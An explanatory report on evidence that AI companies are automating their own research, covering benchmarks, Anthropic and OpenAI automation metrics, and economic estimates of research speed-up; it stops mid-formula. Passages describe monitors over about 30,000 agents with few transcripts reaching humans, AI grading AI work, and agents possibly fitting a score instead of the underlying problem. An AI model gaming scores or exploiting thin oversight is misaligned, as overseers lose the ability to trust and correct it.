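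On this scale, the best available model's score rose from about 126 (GPT-4) to 150 (GPT-5), then to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The speed-up began close to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch warns that the measures showing a speed-up are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

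Epoch's figures show no sign of a second speed-up in 2026. Its latest rate is 14 ECI points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic also has its own version, the AECI. Forecasters use a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months. That rate agrees with METR's, which is reassuring, but some agreement is expected because forecasters derived the rule from METR's own models.

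Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now top the Artificial Analysis index. Fable leads only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models are tied at 62, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### Two benchmarks that fell in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. GPT-6 Astra has two reported scores from 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

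Both September figures come from ARC Prize, but they were measured with different harnesses, the software that passes the game's state to the model and its moves back to the game. The 62.7% score comes from the standard harness used for every model, and the 99.9% score from one with features OpenAI designed for managing what the model remembers. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, points out on its blog that if ChatGPT normally keeps its reasoning from one step to the next, a test that allows this is arguably more realistic. But the chart in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* exaggerates the jump by comparing the 99.9% with scores that older models got under worse conditions. The fair comparison is 30% to 62.7% in six weeks, which is still a fast gain.

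FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set, which reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on this different test, which OpenAI rounds up to 98% and the newsletter Latent Space describes as "completely saturating" the benchmark. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Errors in an answer key usually lower a strong model's score, so some of the earlier models' failures may have been due to errors in the benchmark. Those errors can't explain much of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they could easily distort a comparison between two models a few points apart.

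With the hardest tier used up, new mathematics is a natural next test. OpenAI said in its launch post that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One result in the manuscripts is about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers, cannot be zero. Another is a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of shapes.

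Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Such a proof is very hard to fake, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. OpenAI warns that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those by reading them, which can take months for a single hard paper.

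### Work that a program cannot score

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a program can check, and such tasks are less common in real research. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Its tasks involve no other agents and seldom limit resources, mistakes rarely have consequences, and its estimates of how long the tasks take humans come from a small, unrepresentative sample. METR lists most of these differences itself. It adds that its estimates are for someone new to the project, so an experienced employee would often be faster, and that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running a test on it.

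Witkin goes too far, though, because a benchmark that mismeasures the level of ability can still measure the trend correctly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, often with poorer data. It found similar exponential growth, but the time horizons differed widely between domains.

For its November update, METR tested judgement directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own job. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none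 met the standard it expects of an employee.

Another METR test is closer to AI research and compares the cost of progress by people and by models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. It then gave six models up to $10,000 a run to improve on an already excellent record. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The best model was cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. All six models are older than Astra, and the estimate of human cost is very uncertain, but the agents did only modestly well even though success on this test is easy to score.

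In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's 50% success threshold is too low, since AI systems' chief weakness is unreliability and nobody has figures for 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring 99% would take a great many very short tasks, and that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

Data from inside the companies suggest that benchmark trends may not hold for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for badly specified tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from the benchmarks are more than 30 times longer. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than forecast.

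Growth looks faster at a 50% success rate. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve, fitted to those figures with three and six hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than on METR's own tasks, though from a far lower level. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17. This is a rough calculation from two points per month, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. But it would explain how Naam and METR can both be right, because the agents now sometimes finish much longer tasks without having become much more dependable on short ones. Such agents can still be very useful to a company when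 a failed attempt does little harm and a person or program notices it quickly.

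## How much of their own research the companies have handed to AI

The argument's second premise is that the companies can hand AI research over to AI. One way to test it is to look at how much they have already handed over. Both companies published figures on this in 2026, but the figures measure very different things, such as lines of code, hours of agent runtime, and how often an agent finishes the task a researcher gave it. Nearly all the figures rose during the year, although almost all come from the company they describe, which often used one of its own models to judge the results.

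### Who writes Anthropic's code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent.

The Decoder's headline on the same report gives a higher figure, saying Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. This matches a public estimate by Anthropic's leaders and isn't a later measurement. The estimate counts scripts and experimental code as well as production code. Engineers write many scripts that they run once and throw away, which is natural work to give an agent. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* repeats a third figure, from TIME, that Claude writes 70% to 90% of the code used to develop future models. The three figures don't conflict, because each is a share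 of a different total.

Anthropic considers 80% a conservative estimate of the share of its code that Claude writes. Its system for attributing code misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining 20% includes code that other programs generated automatically, so people typed less than 20%.

Claude writes more than 80% of the code, but that doesn't mean engineers write less by hand than before. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If the 2024 output is one unit and Claude's share is exactly 80%, people write 1.6 of the eight units in 2026, which could be more than they wrote by hand in 2024. They probably don't write that much, since Claude's true share is above 80% and one employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months. At a share of 90%, people would write 0.8 units. But Claude could have reached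 a very high share mostly by adding to what people wrote, while replacing little of it.

Some of the added code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. No company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes raised Claude's share of the code without replacing anyone's work.

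The share of code also doesn't measure how much direction Claude needed. A line counts as Claude's whether the engineer planned every function or typed a one-sentence request. Anthropic gets closer to measuring this by having a Claude model read the records of Claude Code sessions. The model marks a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Somewhat lenient grading could not account for all of a rise that large. However, staff choose which problems to bring to Claude, and Anthropic warns that changes in those choices can move the rate in the short term.

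### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how independently Claude works across all of AI research and development. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of this work that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic took the scale from Epoch AI, which had proposed it three months earlier. Economists who study automation often use O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. Its tasks for computer scientists are too broad to be much use for tracking AI research, so Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty narrower tasks at a frontier AI company. One group covers monitoring training runs, catching problems and fixing them. Epoch rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

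| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | More than 64% |
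| 0 to 2 | Nothing, an occasional convenience, or help with parts of a task that a person mostly does | Less than 10% |

Raj gives the shares for levels 4 and 5 and says more than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above. The other two entries follow by subtraction.

On the tasks counted in the 26%, a person still writes the request, corrects Claude's course and approves the result. Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement requires level 5 on every task essential to building a successor, and in August no measured area had reached that level.

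The rise from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the line between levels 3 and 4 falls. If a quarter of all tasks sat just below that line in February, a modest improvement in the model would have moved them all up to level 4. That would raise the average level by only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so the same change looks much larger as a share than as an average. The next quarter of the work may not follow in another six months, because the remaining tasks could be much further from the line.

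The line between leading and collaborating is a matter of judgement. If an agent wrote an evaluation after two rounds of comments, one rater might say it led the work and another that it collaborated. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". At Anthropic the raters are the company's own models, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate work done by AI. If the models always overstate Claude's role by the same amount, the 26% is too high but the growth is real. If they overstated it more as the agents' reports became more polished, part of the growth is not real. An outside rater could check by scoring a random sample of the same tasks.

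Surveying staff may not work any better. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February and found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

### Two research tasks with a score

A program can score the results of some research tasks, including one that Anthropic gives every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

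The 52-fold speed-up applies only to this one program. A run that used to take an hour would finish in about 70 seconds. Anthropic's real training runs and its research did not speed up by anything like that factor. Anthropic says the speed-up depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that comparing models with each other, or a model with a person, is more informative than the factor.

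AI has made much smaller gains on code that experts had already tuned. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% on the NanoGPT speedrun. A frontier company's code for its largest runs is much more like these two cases than like Anthropic's test, because engineers have a strong incentive to tune code that costs so much to run.

The test is still good evidence that Claude can run a loop of small experiments toward a fixed goal, and do it better than a skilled person in the time a person would normally spend. But the person who set up the test had already decided what to optimise, what counted as correct and how to measure success.

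The second task leaves more to the agents. It concerns a worry in AI safety, that people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To study this now, researchers use a weak model as a stand-in for the people and ask it to supervise a stronger one. The floor is the score the weak supervisor gets by itself. The ceiling is the score the strong model gets after training on correct answers. A method for learning from weak supervision gets a score somewhere between the two, and the measure of success is

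share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, recovering 23% of the gap would give a score of 64.6, and recovering 97% would give 79.4.

Anthropic reports that in its AI-run safety project of April 2026, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. Several Claude agents then worked on the problem in parallel, sharing what they found, and recovered 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working an ordinary week put in about 80 hours between them, so the agents had ten times as long. Few research groups would have given the two people ten weeks, and it is unclear how much of the gap they would have recovered in that time.

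As with the training code, the agents had a score to raise, and they could keep running experiments and checking the score until the budget ran out. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents may have found something that suited the experimental setup more than the underlying problem. This is a common danger when people or AI systems work hard to raise a single score. Human researchers usually notice it by asking whether a result is too good, and in this case people had to do that.

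Researchers outside the companies, such as OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, have also tried for years to get AI models to train and improve new AI systems, according to the Los Angeles Times. John Thickstun of Cornell thinks those efforts brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It relied on its own measurements and published several of them, mostly on how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, though OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

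OpenAI also compares the time agents spend running with the time people spend working. Until June, the agents' total was smaller than the people's. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is just under 25 hours, or about what one agent per researcher would log if it ran day and night. As eWeek points out, the figure measures the work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It counts six hours spent on a wrong approach the same as six hours spent solving the problem.

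Agents' success rates are more direct evidence about the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long researchers' requests would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, excluding cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are at most a day's work, while OpenAI's definition of the intern includes tasks that take a few days. Human interns need steering too, so the name may be fair. But the evidence supports the announcement better if "under human direction" means that someone checks in during the task, not just that someone assigns it.

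OpenAI estimated a 35% success rate for October on tasks of four to eight hours. If that includes tasks with interventions, and the share needing them had not changed since the summer, fewer than about one in six succeeded without help. But according to the headline of iXBT's report on these figures, the agents complete tasks independently, so 35% may already be the unaided rate. Either way, most tasks of that length still fail or need a person. Naam applied a stricter standard to OpenAI's data, an 80% success rate, and estimated that the agents meet it only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

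Leaving out the unclear cases probably makes the agents look more capable than they are. It is much harder to tell whether an analysis of a puzzling result is right than whether a program now runs, so the excluded tasks are likely to include more of the open-ended research that agents find hardest.

Some of OpenAI's best evidence comes from how often its researchers ask colleagues for help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that took up the questions. Unlike lines of code or hours of runtime, these measures can improve only if researchers need less help from colleagues. The declines suggest that agents have taken over a good part of troubleshooting, which is real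 research work but doesn't determine what a company discovers.

### What people still decide

OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by Epoch's list, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, including notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output.

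That fraction is measured in tokens, which makes it hard to interpret. A decision to drop a line of research takes one sentence, while the code to pursue it may take thousands of lines. Even if agents made half of OpenAI's decisions, planning would be a small part of what they write. OpenAI's statement that people still make those decisions is better evidence. Anthropic likewise says people are still ahead at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

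Anthropic has tried to measure how Claude's research decisions compare with those of researchers. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

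These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two results can be put together. Let p be the share of all decisions in which the researcher goes astray. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest, its overall rate is

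0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

which exceeds one half only if p is above about 0.68. A researcher would have to take the wrong turn two times out of three before it paid to let the model decide everything. Ordinary decisions, neither clearly good nor clearly bad, are missing from both sets, so this is only a rough guide. The rise from 51% to 64% is a better sign for the premise than either level, though it compares two models on the same 129 moments with a Claude model as judge.

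A model doesn't have to beat a researcher's judgment most of the time to be useful. If it can show the researcher a better option when they are about to waste a day, the two together do better than the researcher alone, and the researcher would still make every decision.

People also supervise the agents, but the number of agents limits how closely they can do it. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could take it, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a person. According to Business Today, one or two in every thousand transcripts were flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. So at most about one transcript in a million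 reached a human reviewer this way.

The engineers who start the agents also see some of the agents' work and can question a result that looks wrong, but a person who "supervises" at level 4 mostly sees what the agent reports at the end. Anthropic has begun to hand over part of the checking too. A Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the codebase for defects before anyone merges them. Anthropic ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website.

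### Why the figures cannot be compared

Anthropic's 76% success rate and OpenAI's 35% don't show which company has automated more of its research, because they measure different things and neither can be converted into the other. Anthropic's rate is for open-ended problems, which it classifies by how well the engineer understands the goal, so a problem that takes ten minutes can qualify. OpenAI's is for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, however clear the goal is. The companies also define success differently. Anthropic counts a Claude Code session as a success if the user didn't need to correct the agent. In its September data, OpenAI counted a task as a success even when a researcher had stepped in several times.

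The counts of agents are no more reliable. Thirty thousand agents running day and night put in 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day. If, for example, 3,000 people were directing them, that would be 30 agent-workdays per person, about ten times OpenAI's 3.1. Anthropic might use ten times as many agents per person. But its count includes engineering as well as research, and the two companies may differ on whether an agent counts as working while it waits for a training run to finish. A company can also multiply its count by having each agent split its task among ten others.

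Anthropic and OpenAI both use Epoch's vocabulary, but they measure different things with it. Anthropic uses the scale to rate how independently Claude does each kind of work. OpenAI uses the list of tasks to sort what its agents write. This shows what the agents spend their effort on but not who directs the work, since an agent could write most of the words in a category while a researcher dictated every step.

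Comparisons within one company over time are safer, provided that the company keeps its method fixed and its staff don't change what they ask AI to do. On that basis, both companies have good evidence that AI took over much more of the work of carrying out research in 2026. There is little evidence that AI is taking over the choice of what to research, and most of it comes from a test in which the person had already made a mistake.

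In principle, an outside group with access to both companies' records could compare them by rating the same list of tasks by the same rules. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators who would, among other things, monitor key metrics, according to Raj, and OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. The outside group would have to keep revising its list. Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need to do some tasks that people do, such as writing a memo to summarise the main findings, and might make progress in ways that look nothing like present research. A company could then stop needing its researchers even if some tasks on the list were still rated 2.

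## Why work done by AI does not translate directly into faster progress

Writing code is only part of research, and some of the extra code AI writes is worth little. So although Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, the company is not necessarily moving about five times as fast as it would without AI. The argument's third premise, that handing research over to AI speeds up progress, therefore needs evidence beyond the share of work AI does.

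### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can run on several of them at once. The same arithmetic applies to a research team. Suppose a project used to take one unit of time, and AI now does a fraction f of it s times faster. The part without AI still takes 1 − f, and the rest takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives

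speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half the work 8 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of the old time, so it goes about 1.8 times faster. If AI does four fifths of the work 10 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only 2 times faster in the first case and 5 times faster in the second, because the rest of the work would take just as long as before.

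The fraction f is a share of the time the work took before AI, not a share of the code. If an engineer used to spend two hours of an eight-hour day writing code, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would make the engineer only a third faster. The other six hours might include waiting for experiments to finish, which takes just as long whoever wrote the code.

It is also easy to overestimate s. An agent that writes in five minutes what used to take an hour looks 12 times faster, but the speedup is only 3 times if an engineer then spends fifteen minutes checking the result.

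Anthropic says that as its staff produced more code, human code review became a new bottleneck. The company thinks organisations may get better at finding and fixing such bottlenecks, in which case 1 − f would shrink over time.

### Doing more of what has become cheap

Amdahl's law assumes that a project stays the same, but people change their plans when part of the work takes less time. A researcher who used to argue with colleagues about which of three designs to build can now have an agent build all three. How much this helps depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and interpreting results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, a team needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs frames and wheels. The higher σ is, the more easily code and other work can replace each other.

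The usual textbook case is the Cobb-Douglas function, where σ = 1:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is the amount of research done, C the amount of code, N the amount of other work, and β the share of time spent coding before AI. If β is one half and coding becomes 8 times faster, the researcher should still spend half the day coding. This produces 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work, so the researcher does √8 ≈ 2.83 times as much research.

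Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.8 for the same improvement because it corresponds to σ = 0, where extra code is useless without more of the other work. In that case, the researcher should cut coding to a ninth of the day and spend the rest on other work, so that the output of both grows 1.8-fold. The amount of code people choose to write is therefore some evidence of how useful they find it.

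### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic says the eightfold growth in its engineers' daily code output since 2024 "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, but doesn't say by how much. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion rather than METR's, tried to estimate the difference (Kwa, 2026).

Kwa estimates researcher uplift, U, which is how many times faster all researchers would have to work, at everything, to match the benefit of AI. He assumes that AI helps only with coding, that coding used to take half of researchers' time, and that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. If g is how many times more code a person produces in an hour of coding, and M is the growth in total code, then

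U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic reports that M is 8. With that value, the two equations give g and U for any chosen σ other than 1. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas result applies.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
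| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers should have shifted their time away from coding, so they could produce 8 times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster. If it is a good substitute, they should be coding nearly all day, and a fourfold speed-up would be enough. The estimated uplift is between about 2.5 and 3 in both cases. This is partly luck, because σ, the measure of how easily code substitutes for other work, has almost no effect on the uplift when code output has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Kwa rules out σ = 0, where total code could not have more than doubled, and considers anything below 0.5 implausible.

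The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa's 50% is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, so data from Anthropic on how its researchers spent their time would improve the estimate a good deal.

Kwa also considers why the added lines may be worth less than the old ones. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold growth to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth, because output per person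 rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

Some of his colleagues disagree. Nate Rush objected that the discounts should be multiplied together. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff are producing only about 2.7 times as much real code, for an uplift of 1.6 in the Cobb-Douglas case. One reader argued that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which win customers but do little for research. Another, who uses agents to build software, reported that good product ideas were about as frequent as before, though they had become easier to test.

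The most damaging objection is that people may not divide their time well. Kwa infers the code's value from researchers' choice to spend time producing it. But writing code with an agent can be fun, and it is easy to be proud of a large number of lines. Kwa gives examples of barely useful code from METR, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

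Progress also depends on computing power, so even a correct figure for researcher uplift wouldn't equal the speed-up of progress. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, which calculates the speed-up by raising the growth in effective labour to the power 0.55 and multiplying it by the growth in computing raised to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.77, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

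### How much faster people think they are

Another way to estimate uplift is to ask the people who use AI, but their answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which at the time mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

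The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had slowed them to 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is harder to dismiss because people who do a task with AI still don't experience how long it would have taken without it.

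In August 2025, METR began a study to update the result, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) found that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants chose not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

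METR thinks its estimates of how much AI speeds up developers are probably too low, because the tasks on which AI helped most were missing from the data. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier for developers to decline to take part. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. AI had probably made these developers faster by early 2026, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

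In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so extra projects shouldn't have inflated the answers. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*,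 the figure taken literally would mean that Anthropic would gladly give up the AI if each technical employee could instead do four hours' work in every hour.

By October 2026, the average speedup reported by staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model had risen to about 12 times. This was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR collected these figures from informal Slack polls and from interviews during its investigation of Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

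Amdahl's law gives another reason for doubt. To do a 40-hour week's work 12 times faster, a researcher would have to fit all the meetings, reading, thinking and waiting that AI doesn't speed up into 3 hours and 20 minutes. Some staff may work that way, but many were more likely thinking of the tasks they give to AI, or counting work they would never otherwise have done.

Anthropic's leaders have been more cautious than its staff. In February 2026, the median employee in an internal survey thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, while Dario Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling every researcher's output would produce a speed-up of about 46%, so the staff probably overestimated the gain or Amodei underestimated it. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said in November that it was still hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding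 up Anthropic's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### From code to finished work

Company records don't rely on self-reports, but they measure output more easily than value. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the codebase.

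Active developers at one company went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output per person had only doubled, even though the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI by then. AI may not have caused all of that increase. A study by He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with coworkers in the same months, and its main estimate is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though these probably understate an effect that grows with use.

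The extra pull requests appear to have contained real work, since they were larger than before and more of them added features or fixed bugs. But nobody measured how much the added code accomplished. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in newer parts of the codebase and a statistically insignificant 12% in parts created before 2022.

Review came under strain because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which left each reviewer with twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. The company got past the bottleneck largely by having AI do the checking too, and the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Automating review avoids the limit described by Amdahl's law, provided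 that the human checks the company dropped weren't catching much. The same shift could be riskier in research, because a subtle mistake in an experiment may never prompt anyone to undo it.

People are also reviewing public code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI and reports that the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines of code fell, even on pull requests with no sign of AI use.

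In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the work through to finished software. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people on the code-hosting site GitHub. With all the tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

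Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human effort that each stage requires, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between that effort and the output of the stage before. When σ is below 1, even unlimited output from one stage raises the output of the next by a factor of at most

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

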